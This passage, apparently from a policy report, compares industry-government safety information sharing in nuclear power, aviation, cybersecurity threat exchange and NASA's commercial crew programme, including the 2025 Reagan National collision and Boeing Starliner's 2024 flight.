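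The consumer group objected that agencies and companies could now agree to treat information as "voluntary" even when the agency had the power to demand it. The NRC could have required these reports. The majority replied that FOIA does not oblige an agency to use its powers to maximize disclosure. This is a fair reading of the statute, but the objection still has force, because an agency that wants an easy relationship with an industry can avoid publicity by requesting information instead of requiring it.

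The court had kept the older, stricter test for information that companies were required to hand over. The Supreme Court abolished that test in 2019 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a case about a newspaper's request for individual shops' food stamp sales. Information is now confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. The justices did not decide whether the promise is essential. The distinction between voluntary and compulsory information therefore matters much less than it did in 1992, and companies have gained protection for both.

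Since 2016, Congress has let an agency withhold a record only if the agency reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York held that, for business information, the harm must be to the company's commercial or financial interests. An agency following that ruling would need to explain how publishing a safety report would hurt the company, which is more than the 1992 decision required.

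### Did the institute make plants safer?

American nuclear plants became much more reliable after INPO began its work. Between 1980 and 2000, their output rose from about 56 percent to 88 percent of what they could have generated by running constantly at full power. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year to fewer than one by the late 1990s. Automatic shutdowns protect the plant, but a plant that needs many of them has too many faults or mistakes.

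*The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the trade association NEI, found that performance, including worker and public safety, had improved consistently over the previous twenty years. It credited the utilities' safety culture, a strong independent regulator, INPO, and the NRC's decision to concentrate on the largest risks. NEI has reason to praise the industry's own institute, so its credit to the regulator is notable.

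Other changes could also explain the improvement at US nuclear plants. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required better training, instruments and emergency procedures, and stationed inspectors at the plants. Operators gained experience, and some of the worst performers closed. From the late 1990s, a few specialist companies bought many reactors, and plants that sold power at market prices had more to gain from staying open. These changes overlapped with INPO's work, and because INPO covered every US plant from the start, there are no non-members to compare with members.

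INPO probably had some effect on safety, because it passed warnings between companies that had not reliably shared them and got the attention of executives who had left nuclear plants to their engineers. The size of that effect is unknown. INPO probably depended on the NRC, as Peach Bottom suggests, because executives who ignored their peers knew that the regulator could shut down their plants.

High output is an imperfect measure of safety. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that acid had eaten a hole through the reactor's steel lid, leaving a lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. The company had put production ahead of inspection, and the NRC had allowed it to delay a check. INPO's reviews had not prevented the problem either.

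### The reactor pilot programme since 2025

After 1974 the NRC regulated commercial reactors, while the DOE oversaw a small number of experimental ones on government land. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that put the DOE in charge of commercial test reactors as well. According to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025), the order required the Energy Secretary to approve at least three, with the goal of each reaching criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. Some companies are building their reactors outside the national laboratories. The DOE now both promotes these reactors and decides whether they are safe enough to run, as the AEC once did.

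In June 2025 DOE officials met the companies and described the schedule. "That is the speed at which we are expecting you to move," said Seth Cohen, a DOE lawyer, in a recording quoted by KERA News (2026). That autumn and winter, the DOE rewrote its internal orders on reactor safety, security and environmental protection.

In January 2026 NPR obtained the new orders and reported that the DOE had shared them with the companies but not with the public (OPB, *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, 2026). A month later NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* reported that there were ten companies. By then the Idaho laboratory, which runs the programme, had posted the orders online, and it told NPR so in response to a FOIA request. The DOE wrote in its letter that it had "recently completed the process" of publishing them. All of these stories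 come from NPR, but the DOE's letter supports their central claim that the companies had the rules first.

A regulator has to show companies the rules they must follow, and officials often discuss drafts with them, but it was unusual for the DOE to be using these rules while no outsider could examine or challenge them. Lyman (2026), in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*, a statement for the Union of Concerned Scientists, complained that the DOE had replaced hundreds of pages of detailed requirements with vague standards that would be hard to enforce. The group has criticised reactor regulation since 1971, so its view was predictable. Shorter rules might suit reactors much smaller than a commercial plant, which contain less radioactive material, but independent engineers had no chance to test that argument before the DOE adopted the rules.

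The programme met its deadline. The Department of Energy announced that Antares Nuclear had reached criticality first, at the Idaho laboratory. Valar Atomics followed on or shortly before 4 June (Department of Energy, 2026). The department's *Learn more about Nuclear* also reports that Deployable Energy reached criticality by 1 July and Aalo Atomics on 4 July itself. At least three of the four companies ran "zero-power" tests, in which the chain reaction gives off almost no heat. These tests check the physics of the core but reveal very little about whether the cooling would work in an accident, which Oak Ridge and Idaho studied in the 1970s.

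In August the DOE's reactor innovation centre chose 13 more projects from 12 companies for a related scheme (Patel, 2026, *NRIC Adds 13 Projects to Nuclear Energy Launch Pad*). On 22 October the NRC finished a rule that lets applicants for commercial licences use analyses and test data from reactors authorised by the DOE or the Department of War (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). The rule could give the NRC real measurements where it would otherwise have had only a company's calculations. Its staff will also have to decide how far to trust safety analyses that another department accepted under its own, looser rules.

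## Pooled incident reports: aviation compared with cybersecurity

The nuclear industry runs INPO itself, but in aviation and cybersecurity, federal agencies take part in exchanging warnings. Companies tell the government and one another about mistakes, near misses and attacks, and federal law protects them when they do. The aviation scheme has grown for decades, while airline deaths have fallen steeply. The main cybersecurity scheme lost more than half its members in two years.

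### How aviation collects reports of mistakes

Many aviation hazards first appear as small errors, such as a pilot descending too early or a controller losing track of an aircraft. Often only the person who made the error knows about it, and that person has good reason not to tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence. So in 1976 the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because it has no power to punish anyone in aviation.

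Pilots, controllers, mechanics and flight attendants can send NASA a confidential account of a safety incident. Regulations forbid the FAA to use the account for enforcement unless it concerns an accident or a crime. The NTSB, the independent board that investigates transport accidents, describes the next steps in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). NASA's experts read each account and warn the people concerned if the danger is urgent. They then combine accounts of the same event, remove identifying details and add the result to a public database that goes back to 1988.

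Airlines also run reporting programmes for their own staff. A committee of management, union and FAA representatives decides whether to accept each report, and rejects any involving gross negligence, crime, drugs or alcohol. Nobody can use an accepted report to discipline the employee, and regulations keep it from the public. Air traffic controllers have a similar programme.

Pilots don't notice or report everything, so airlines also study the data their aircraft record in flight. The recordings can show, for example, that crews often approach a particular runway too fast, even if none of them has reported it.

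Since 2007 the FAA and the airlines have pooled safety data through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the government, holds and analyses the data, so an airline does not have to hand its raw records to a rival. The pool now includes hundreds of thousands of reports from pilots and controllers, radar data from more than 120 million flights and recorder data from more than 32 million. Some of this data is public. Only contributing companies can use the confidential part, and they see combined figures rather than one another's files.

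A joint body called the Commercial Aviation Safety Team decides what to do about the hazards. It grew out of two crashes in 1996, of a ValuJet aircraft in Florida and a TWA aircraft near New York, which together killed 340 people. *A Stellar CAST* (Matthews 2007) recounts that President Clinton appointed a commission under Vice President Al Gore, which in February 1997 set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 percent in ten years. Manufacturers and airlines were already forming their own safety group. The joint team brought together Boeing, Airbus, engine makers, airline associations, pilots' unions and government agencies.

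The team works out what would have prevented past accidents, looks for new risks in the pooled data, and ranks the possible fixes. Airlines adopt the chosen fixes voluntarily. According to an overview by the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, the team then monitors whether each fix is working and changes those that are not. Few of the partnerships described so far checked whether anyone had become safer.

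### What the 83 percent figure means

The FAA reports that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. It gives this figure in *Out Front on Airline Safety* and, in nearly the same words, in a briefing for the road safety agency, NHTSA (2016). The figure also appeared in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's winning nomination for the Collier Trophy, an aviation prize. According to NASA, a member of the team, the airlines' trade association wrote the nomination. The figure therefore comes from organizations that share credit for the improvement.

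The commission had set its goal for the rate of fatal accidents, while the 83 percent refers to the risk of death, which also depends on how many people each accident kills. Airline crashes are so rare that a single one can change either measure a great deal. The 83 percent also looks better because the period ended before February 2009, when a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, and killed 50 people. But no American airline had another crash on that scale until January 2025, so the improvement was real even if 83 percent is too precise.

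It is harder to say how much of it the team caused. The FAA credits the team's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". For example, crashes in which a crew flies a sound aircraft into the ground were once a leading cause of airline deaths. The team promoted systems that warn pilots of terrain ahead, but the FAA also required them on airliners under a rule it issued in 2000, and newer aircraft came with better equipment anyway. Nearly every large airline took part, so, as with INPO, there is no group of non-members for comparison.

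The team probably deserves a fair share of the credit. It gave airlines a ranked list of measures, and they adopted many of them without an order from the FAA. The airlines had strong motives to act, because a crash frightens passengers away from every airline and they knew the FAA could turn a recommendation into a rule.

### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter hit a PSA Airlines regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was on Route 4, which the FAA had drawn along the east bank of the Potomac River with a ceiling of 200 feet. Even a helicopter that kept to that ceiling could pass only about 75 feet below an airliner landing on runway 33.

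NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025), an urgent report published five weeks after the accident, covers 944,179 commercial arrivals and departures there between October 2021 and December 2024. In that period, airliners and helicopters came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times. In 85 cases they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

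The larger number is less alarming than it sounds, because pilots at this airport routinely kept clear of helicopters by sight, and passing within a mile was often normal. The 85 closer encounters, about two a month for more than three years, are more worrying.

Several separate systems held evidence of the danger, and different people had access to each.

| Record | Who could see it | Close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport |
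|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' reports | Airlines and the ASIAS pool | 85 (February 2020 to October 2024) |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | The FAA and the pool | 26 (January 2011 to August 2023) |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | The FAA and the pool | 90 (March 2013 to March 2024) |
| NASA's reporting system | Anyone | 33 (1988 to 2024) |
| FAA software that scans radar data | The FAA and the pool | About 390 encounters a month within one nautical mile and 400 feet |
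| Army near-miss reports | The Army | None (October 2019 to February 2025) |

Some of the reports described almost exactly what later happened. Pilots complained of helicopters flying above their permitted height and of confusion during landings on runway 33. In April 2024 an airline pilot told NASA about passing roughly 300 feet above a helicopter that air traffic control had not mentioned, and suggested keeping airplanes and helicopters further apart.

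These reports are easier to find in hindsight than they were at the time. The 85 pilots' reports were about half a percent of the 16,116 that airline staff had filed about the airport, and the 90 compulsory reports were among 172,518, so finding them required someone to be looking for helicopters. The FAA had software for that purpose, developed with MITRE. The software flagged 874 risky events in the area between June 2022 and May 2025, but FAA reviewers classed none of them as near collisions. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the investigating board, says in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026) that the reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, rather than how dangerous the encounter was.

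The FAA also had no standard definition of "too close", so nobody could track whether encounters were becoming more common. In a presentation to the board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026) noted that even estimates made after the accident conflicted.

The people best placed to reduce the risk of a collision often knew least about it. A helicopter can set off an airliner's collision alarm without its own crew getting a warning, and the FAA had no process for telling the helicopter's operator afterwards. When one operator learned that its aircraft had been setting off these alarms, it changed its procedures. The Army did not belong to the ASIAS pool and did not analyse flight data from its helicopters. Price reported that 49 percent of the helicopters on Route 4 had exceeded the height limit at least once. PSA belonged to the pool, but it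 could not see the radar measurements of how close the aircraft were coming.

The tower's controllers had seen the problem years earlier. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same place in 2013, a working group of controllers proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4. Their superiors did not adopt the idea, and members recalled getting no explanation. The group then asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground.

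So the reporting worked, at least among airline pilots and the tower's controllers, and the failure came afterwards. In March 2025, Homendy told reporters that the data came from a voluntary system "that FAA could have used any time", FlightGlobal reported. But the count of 15,214 matches the output of the radar software, which does not rely on voluntary reports. This strengthens her criticism, because the FAA did not need any company's goodwill to obtain the count.

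In January 2026 the NTSB blamed the midair collision of a PSA Airlines jet and an Army helicopter mainly on the FAA, for putting the helicopter route so close to a runway approach and failing to act on data and recommendations. It also blamed the helicopter crew for not keeping clear of the jet and the Army for not warning pilots about errors in their altimeters. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists a lack of effective data sharing as a contributing factor.

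Confidentiality had made outside scrutiny harder too. Under a 2012 memorandum of understanding, the investigating board can request pooled data only about specific airline accidents, and it needs approval from the pool's executive board both to get the data and to publish it. These limits reassure airlines, but they meant that investigators could not search the pool for dangers before a fatal accident. The investigators have recommended a public database of close encounters and a process for promptly telling everyone involved in one. Neither would require the FAA to name pilots who reported their own mistakes.

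### Threat sharing in cybersecurity

In the early 2010s, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began signing CRADAs with companies that wanted to join its Cyber Information Sharing and Collaboration Program. Few of the companies expected to invent anything with the department, but a CRADA would keep their information confidential.

Members sent the department traces of attacks on their networks, such as the internet addresses that hostile traffic came from. DHS analysts removed the sender's name, compared the traces with other reports and sent warnings to the rest of the group. Members could also meet the analysts, work alongside them at the department's operations centre and apply for security clearances to see classified material. The government therefore learned about attacks it could not have observed itself. The scheme was hard to expand quickly because each company had to sign its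 own agreement and people handled the reports by hand.

Congress tried to make sharing easier with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act let the government collect and distribute threat information, and let companies share it voluntarily with the government and each other, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). A company that follows the Act's rules, which include removing irrelevant personal information, cannot be sued for sharing. To keep that protection when it shares with the government, it generally has to use the DHS-run channel. According to Mondaq, the Act also exempts shared information from FOIA, exempts the sharing from antitrust law, and limits how regulators can use the information.

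The Act does not require anyone to share information, warn others or act on a warning. A company could receive notice of an attack on equipment like its own, ignore the notice and still comply with the Act.

The new channel, Automated Indicator Sharing, opened in 2016. Members' computers send "indicators", such as a suspicious address or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, to a government server in a standard format. The server passes them to the other members, usually without naming the source. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency runs the exchange. (It shares the acronym CISA with the Act, which causes endless confusion.)

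The department's inspector general has reviewed the exchange every two years.

| Period | Members | Shared indicators | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–18 | Rising | Rising | Few members sent indicators back; too few staff |
| 2019–20 | Federal members up more than 15 percent, others up 13 percent, to a total of 304 | Rising, by the agency's own account | Most indicators lacked enough context to act on |
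| 2021–22 | Down to 135 | Down 93 percent from 2020 | No plan to recruit or keep members; a federal partner stopped sharing |

DHS OIG (2020), the inspector general's review of the exchange's first years, found that it had gained members and shared more indicators but had made limited progress on their quality. DHS OIG (2022) found much the same for 2019 and 2020. Defense One (2022) reported that the inspector general blamed the exchange's limited functions, a shortage of staff and outside factors.

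Membership and the number of indicators shared then fell sharply. Membership in 2022 was the lowest since 2017, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The agency told the inspector general that indicators fell partly because a federal partner had stopped sharing over security concerns, FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reported. Indicators fell much faster than membership, which suggests that a handful of contributors had supplied most of them. The earlier growth was therefore fragile, and counts of indicators were a poor measure of how many companies were helping one another.

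Despite the fall, many companies exchange warnings about attacks through industry groups or buy them from security firms. But a joint review by several inspectors general, described by Mondaq, found that competitive and legal worries still held private companies back from sharing information.

In September 2025, the DHS inspector general's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* found that the agency had met the Act's requirements but had no final plan for the exchange if the Act expired. The Act expired four days after the inspector general signed the report.

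### A law that keeps expiring

The Act expired on 30 September 2025, at the end of the ten-year term Congress had given it. On 12 November, Congress extended it to 30 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The Act then lapsed again until 3 February, when President Trump signed a renewal lasting until 30 September (Orrick, *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill*, 2026). The renewal applied retroactively to the original expiry date. In September, a stopgap funding bill moved the deadline to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

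The Act will therefore expire again on 11 December unless Congress renews it. The House version of the annual defence bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate version would not, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, who will support a long renewal only if it also restrains the cybersecurity agency. He considers the agency's past work against disinformation a threat to free speech. The Trump administration and 35 business groups want a plain extension. The groups argued in November that AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack.

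It is unclear how much sharing the lapses stopped. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) quotes an executive at a security firm who said that some organisations had paused their programmes entirely until the protections returned. The executive named none of them and sells security services, but the account is plausible because Davis Wright Tremaine was advising companies to review their sharing in case of another lapse.

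### Why the results differ

The automated exchange collapsed while the Act was fully in force, so the lapses cannot explain it. More than half of its members left even though they were protected from lawsuits, FOIA requests and regulators. Aviation also needed legal protection, since few pilots would report their own mistakes without it. But legal protection only removes an obstacle to sharing, and companies also need a reason to take part.

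In an aviation report, a pilot explains what went wrong and often why, and may suggest a remedy that would work for years at every airline. A cybersecurity indicator, such as an attacker's IP address, helps if it arrives quickly, but the attacker can change it, and it doesn't reveal the weakness that let the attacker in. That weakness is the most useful thing for a victim to share and the most embarrassing. The automated exchange did not collect it, which made joining easier but the results less valuable.

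Aviation also puts far more human effort into each report. NASA's experts read the accounts, and the joint team chooses fixes and follows them up. The automated exchange passed data between computers, but it had too few staff to add context and no equivalent of the joint team to recommend changes to defences. The older CRADA programme, with its analysts and meetings, was closer to the aviation model, though smaller and slower.

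Airlines also have to contribute to ASIAS before they can use its confidential data. The automated cybersecurity exchange had no such requirement, and most companies that joined collected other members' indicators without sending any. An exchange with few contributors has little to offer, so members have less reason to stay.

Some of the difference has little to do with how the programs were designed. Hackers adapt to new safety measures, unlike the physical hazards of flying. Airlines could not buy the pooled data elsewhere, while companies can buy warnings about attacks from many security firms. The FAA licenses every airline, but no single regulator oversees the cybersecurity of most American companies. Success in aviation can also be measured by deaths, while the inspector general counted the cybersecurity exchange's members and messages, which is a poor guide to how many attacks it prevented.

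The most important difference is probably that aviation's joint team could turn reports into fixes, and the collision near Reagan National supports this. Confidential reports, radar data and protection from punishment were all in place. But airlines could not move a helicopter route, the Army was outside the pool, and the part of the FAA that controlled the route also decided whether it was dangerous.

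## NASA and commercial crew spacecraft: seeing inside a company's design

In its commercial crew programme, NASA was the customer, a partner in development and the judge of whether a spacecraft was safe enough for astronauts. The FAA, by contrast, regulates airlines but does not buy their aircraft. After the Space Shuttle last flew in 2011, American astronauts could reach the International Space Station only on Russian Soyuz capsules. NASA paid as much as $90 million a seat, according to *Unlocking the Future Space Economy*, an overview by its inspector general. So NASA decided to help private companies design, build and own new spacecraft, and then to buy flights on them.

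The astronauts' safety depended on what NASA wrote into its agreements and how well it used them, because no other agency could set safety rules for the crew. The FAA licenses commercial launches to protect people on the ground, but Congress has largely barred it from regulating the safety of those on board.

### From Space Act agreements to certification contracts

Between 2010 and 2014, NASA funded development mainly through Space Act agreements. It paid a fixed sum for each agreed milestone a company reached, such as a design review, and the company added its own money. In the largest round, in August 2012, NASA promised Boeing up to $460 million and SpaceX up to $440 million.

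A federal agency normally needs a procurement contract to buy something for its own use. Space Act agreements were not purchases, so NASA could not use them to make the companies meet its safety requirements. It published the standards it expected to apply later, and the companies could design to them if they wished. The team that later investigated Boeing's Starliner capsule found that NASA's engineers had been "prohibited from providing feedback during key design phases" (quoted in Zimmerman, *NASA on Starliner*). The engineers also could not insist that a company resolve the comments they did submit.

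In September 2014 NASA signed certification contracts worth $4.2 billion with Boeing and $2.6 billion with SpaceX. NASA could now impose requirements, and each company had to show that its rocket and capsule met them before starting routine flights with astronauts. But both companies had already spent years on their designs, so by the time NASA could reject a basic design choice, changing it had become slow and expensive.

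### Insight and oversight

NASA's engineers distinguish insight, the right to see a company's data, watch its tests and talk to its staff, from oversight, the right to approve or reject what the company does.

| | Space Act agreements | Certification contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Insight | What the company agreed to show, mostly at milestones | Data, tests and staff, within limits set by the contract |
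| Oversight | No power over the design, though NASA could refuse to pay for a missed milestone | NASA could reject safety evidence and refuse certification |
| Who paid | NASA paid its own staff and shared development costs with the company | NASA paid its own staff; the company's fixed price covered the evidence it had to supply |

The fixed price protected taxpayers from cost overruns, but it discouraged both sides from investigating some questions. A company that ran an extra test paid for it out of its profit. If NASA wanted something the contract did not require, it had to negotiate a change and usually pay for it.

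Insight also took a lot of staff time. GAO warned in June 2019 that NASA's capacity to review the companies' safety evidence was making the certification date uncertain. NASA had let both companies postpone submitting some of that evidence, which left its engineers more to review at the end.

### SpaceX: two explosions and a redesign

On 1 September 2016 a Falcon 9 rocket exploded on its launch pad in Florida while SpaceX was fuelling it for an engine test. Nobody was hurt, but the explosion destroyed a commercial satellite. The rocket's helium tanks, which were lined with aluminium and wrapped in carbon fibre, sat inside the liquid oxygen. SpaceX concluded that oxygen had become trapped in buckles between the lining and the wrapping, where friction or breaking fibres could ignite it.

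The accident mattered to NASA because SpaceX planned to fuel the rocket with astronauts already aboard. The company chills its oxygen to make it denser, so the oxygen has to be loaded shortly before launch. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an independent body that Congress set up after a 1967 fire killed three Apollo astronauts, pressed NASA to understand the hazard first. SpaceX returned to flying satellites in January 2017 with a different way of loading the helium, and later redesigned the tanks. In 2018 NASA accepted fuelling with the crew aboard, on condition that SpaceX first demonstrated the procedure. NASA also wanted the final rocket design to fly several times before it carried astronauts.

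SpaceX's engines are better evidence than the tank that NASA changed the company's practice, because SpaceX had other customers and would surely have fixed a tank that destroyed a rocket even without NASA. In February 2017 GAO reported that NASA had told SpaceX that cracks in the engines' turbines were an unacceptable risk for human spaceflight. SpaceX had been launching satellites with those engines, and it redesigned the turbines.

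The second explosion destroyed a Crew Dragon, the capsule SpaceX built for astronauts. The capsule had flown to the space station without a crew in March 2019. On 20 April it blew up on the ground as SpaceX was about to test-fire its escape engines. SpaceX and NASA investigated together and found that liquid oxidiser had leaked into the helium pipes, and that when the system pressurised, the helium drove it into a titanium valve hard enough to start a fire. Engineers had used titanium with this oxidiser for decades and did not expect it to burn in those conditions. SpaceX replaced the valves with discs that seal the pipe completely until high pressure bursts them.

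NASA had reviewed the design and let the capsule dock with an occupied space station a few weeks before a ground test revealed the fault. NASA had not found it through its insight into the design, and could hardly have done so, because no one had data showing the danger.

Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said in December 2019 that the explosion had delayed the company by three or four months and parachute problems by up to eighteen, according to a reader's summary of the interview posted beneath Zimmerman's article. Tests had shown that the loads on the parachutes could exceed what NASA had assumed since the Apollo programme, and Boeing had relied on the same assumption. Shotwell also blamed some of the delay on NASA's demands. SpaceX had wanted to land the capsule on its engines, but switched to parachutes because certifying an engine landing would have taken too long and cost too much,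 and it cut the seats from seven to four.

NASA influenced the design of Crew Dragon, which first carried astronauts in May 2020. NASA certified the spacecraft that November, three years after the original target.

### Boeing's first flight

Starliner first flew, without a crew, in December 2019. The capsule took the wrong time from its rocket and behaved as if it were at a different point in the mission, so it fired its thrusters far too much, used up most of the propellant it needed and never reached the station. While it was in orbit, engineers checked the rest of the software and found a second fault, which they corrected hours before landing. That fault could have made the service module, which carries the main propulsion, hit the crew capsule after the two separated for re-entry.

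Boeing had tested the software in segments instead of running the whole mission from launch to docking. NASA responded by placing its own staff with Boeing's software team, planning more audits and reopening some of Boeing's reports on how it controlled hazards. NASA had similar contracts with both companies but had used its rights more with SpaceX. Steve Stich, who managed the programme, admitted in July 2020 that NASA had spent more time on SpaceX because its methods were newer, and perhaps too little on Boeing's traditional ones.

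The closer attention went to the software, which had just failed in public, although ten thrusters had also failed on the 2019 flight. In August 2021, 13 of 24 oxidiser valves stuck shut before a second attempt, and three more thrusters failed in May 2022 on the flight that first reached the station. According to NASASpaceflight (2026), Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, wrote that investigators had often stopped at a fault's direct cause or accepted the fault as an "unexplained anomaly".

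### The crewed flight of 2024

Starliner launched on 5 June 2024 with two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, for a test of eight to fourteen days. As it approached the station, five thrusters on the service module shut down. The crew temporarily lost full control of the spacecraft, which could not move forward to dock until controllers recovered four of the thrusters. The spacecraft also leaked helium, the gas that pushes propellant to the engines, from seven of eight sections of its plumbing.

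The thrusters had overheated. Emily B (2026) explains in *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* that some of the oxidiser probably boiled before it reached the combustion chamber. The heat also made a Teflon seal in the valve swell and block the flow. Pressure in the chamber fell outside the software's limits, so the software stopped using the thrusters.

NASA brought the capsule back without a crew in September. Another thruster failed during the descent, this time in the crew module, and one more failure affecting the same direction of control would have killed anyone on board. Wilmore and Williams returned in a Crew Dragon in March 2025, after 286 days in space.

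### What NASA saw and what it accepted

In February 2025 NASA appointed an independent team to investigate. The team interviewed 66 people and finished its report in November, and Isaacman published it on 19 February 2026. He had flown twice on Crew Dragon as a private astronaut and risked little by criticising earlier managers, but the team had finished its work before he took office.

It gave three root causes, all organisational, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline*. NASA's "hands-off" contract had limited the agency's insight into Boeing's work. Boeing's engineering was inadequate, and the company had relied on subcontractors without supervising them enough, which left gaps in the evidence that parts could survive flight conditions. NASA's managers had put the companies' success ahead of technical rigour.

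NASA had the least insight into subcontractors' work. Its contract was with Boeing, and another company made the thrusters. If Boeing did not know how hot a supplier's valve would get in flight, NASA was unlikely to find out by reading Boeing's documents. NASA engineers learned a good deal about the failures by firing a thruster on a test stand in New Mexico while the crew waited in orbit.

NASA also missed things it was entitled to know. *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, the NASA inspector general's summary of a June 2026 audit, found that the agency had never used its limited right to see Boeing's flight simulator data, so it did not fully analyse failures in the simulator. The auditors thought Boeing's long experience in space had made NASA overconfident in the company. The engines that bring the capsule out of orbit also lacked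 a backup that NASA required. The flaw dated from early in development, but nobody noticed it until shortly before the crewed flight.

More insight would not have solved the rest of the problem, because NASA already knew that the thrusters might overheat. Tests before the 2019 flight had shown that they could get hotter than Boeing had qualified them for. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, the fullest account of the investigation, NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving it, and the investigators said this mischaracterised its severity.

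The investigators found several reasons why doubts had so little effect. NASA wanted two companies able to carry astronauts, in case one had to stop flying, and staff believed their managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. Launch dates also kept slipping slightly. In the five years before the crewed flight, the programme was within six months of a planned launch for 41 months, which left engineers tired and short of time. In the meetings about how to bring the astronauts home, some engineers felt they had to prove the capsule unsafe, although Boeing should have had to prove it safe. One engineer compared arguing against the majority to "pushing a rock uphill".

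Managers eventually made the right decision and sent Starliner back without its crew, presumably in part because of the dissenters' worries. NASA's engineers could also compare Boeing's account with flight data and their own tests, which they could not have done if NASA had only bought seats on the spacecraft.

The safety panel's view changed as more information came out. According to Tribou's *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*, the panel's report on 2024 commended NASA's handling of the mission. By December 2025, members were complaining that NASA had confused everyone by not declaring a mishap while the astronauts were still on the station. The panel had met regularly with NASA's managers, but it seems to have taken 66 interviews to establish how badly the meetings about the mission had gone.

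### What became public

NASA did not classify the flight as a "Type A mishap", its most serious category, until the day it published the investigation. The inspector general counted 21 months of delay and blamed unclear rules. The category covers any event that costs at least $2 million or involves an unexpected loss of control, and Isaacman put this event's cost at about a hundred times that threshold. Investigators found that concern for the programme's reputation had influenced the earlier decision not to declare a mishap. Classifying the event puts it into the database from which other NASA projects can learn.

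The published report runs to more than 300 pages. NASA and Boeing agreed on redactions to protect proprietary and private information. Much of the section on thrusters and helium leaks is blacked out, as are most of the pictures, while the section on management is less redacted. Engineers at other companies can learn more from the report about NASA's management than about Boeing's hardware. The public still learned far more than it did about Taxol's price or a nuclear plant's rating. NASA had put its own astronauts at risk on television, which made it difficult to stay silent, and a new administrator wanted to show that he was open.

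### Did lighter oversight work?

The case for the commercial approach rests mostly on SpaceX, which by June 2026 had flown twelve crewed missions to the station for NASA. In 2019 the inspector general estimated that a seat would cost about $55 million on Crew Dragon and about $90 million on Starliner. Crew Dragon was also much cheaper than the most expensive Soyuz seats. The fixed price worked as intended when Boeing failed, because Boeing has absorbed most of the extra costs, more than $2 billion by 2025, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

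Taxpayers also bore some of the cost. The inspector general questioned $127.9 million that NASA had paid Boeing early for flights that might never happen. It had already objected to other payments in 2019, putting the amount at $187 million in one summary and $43 million in another.

Zimmerman, a space industry writer who favours free enterprise, argues that NASA gave both companies the same freedom and only Boeing misused it. In this view, NASA should stop buying from Boeing, and returning to close supervision would punish the good companies along with the bad. The Space Shuttle's history gives this argument some support, since NASA controlled the Shuttle's design in detail and still lost two crews after managers accepted hazards that their engineers knew about.

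The safety panel disagrees. In its report on 2025, it concluded that fixed-price contracts for spacecraft still in development had blurred responsibilities and weakened NASA's technical oversight of both companies, according to Military Aerospace's *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026). SpaceQ reported that the panel wants NASA to stop buying unproven spacecraft as if they were a finished service.

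The contracts cannot be the whole explanation, since SpaceX's were much the same. But Zimmerman's comparison is imperfect, because NASA watched SpaceX more closely and SpaceX had been flying a cargo version of Dragon to the station since 2012, which gave it years of flight data before it carried anyone. The most plausible reading is that light oversight can work when the company tests hard and the customer uses the access it has, but is dangerous when the customer relies on the company's reputation. Two companies are a small sample for such a rule.

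Crew Dragon's safety record is also too short to show how safe it is. NASA required the risk of losing the crew to be no more than one in 270 per mission. Even if the real risk were one in 30, the chance of twelve safe flights in a row would be about two in three. SpaceX's private passenger flights add some evidence, but far too little to distinguish the two risks.

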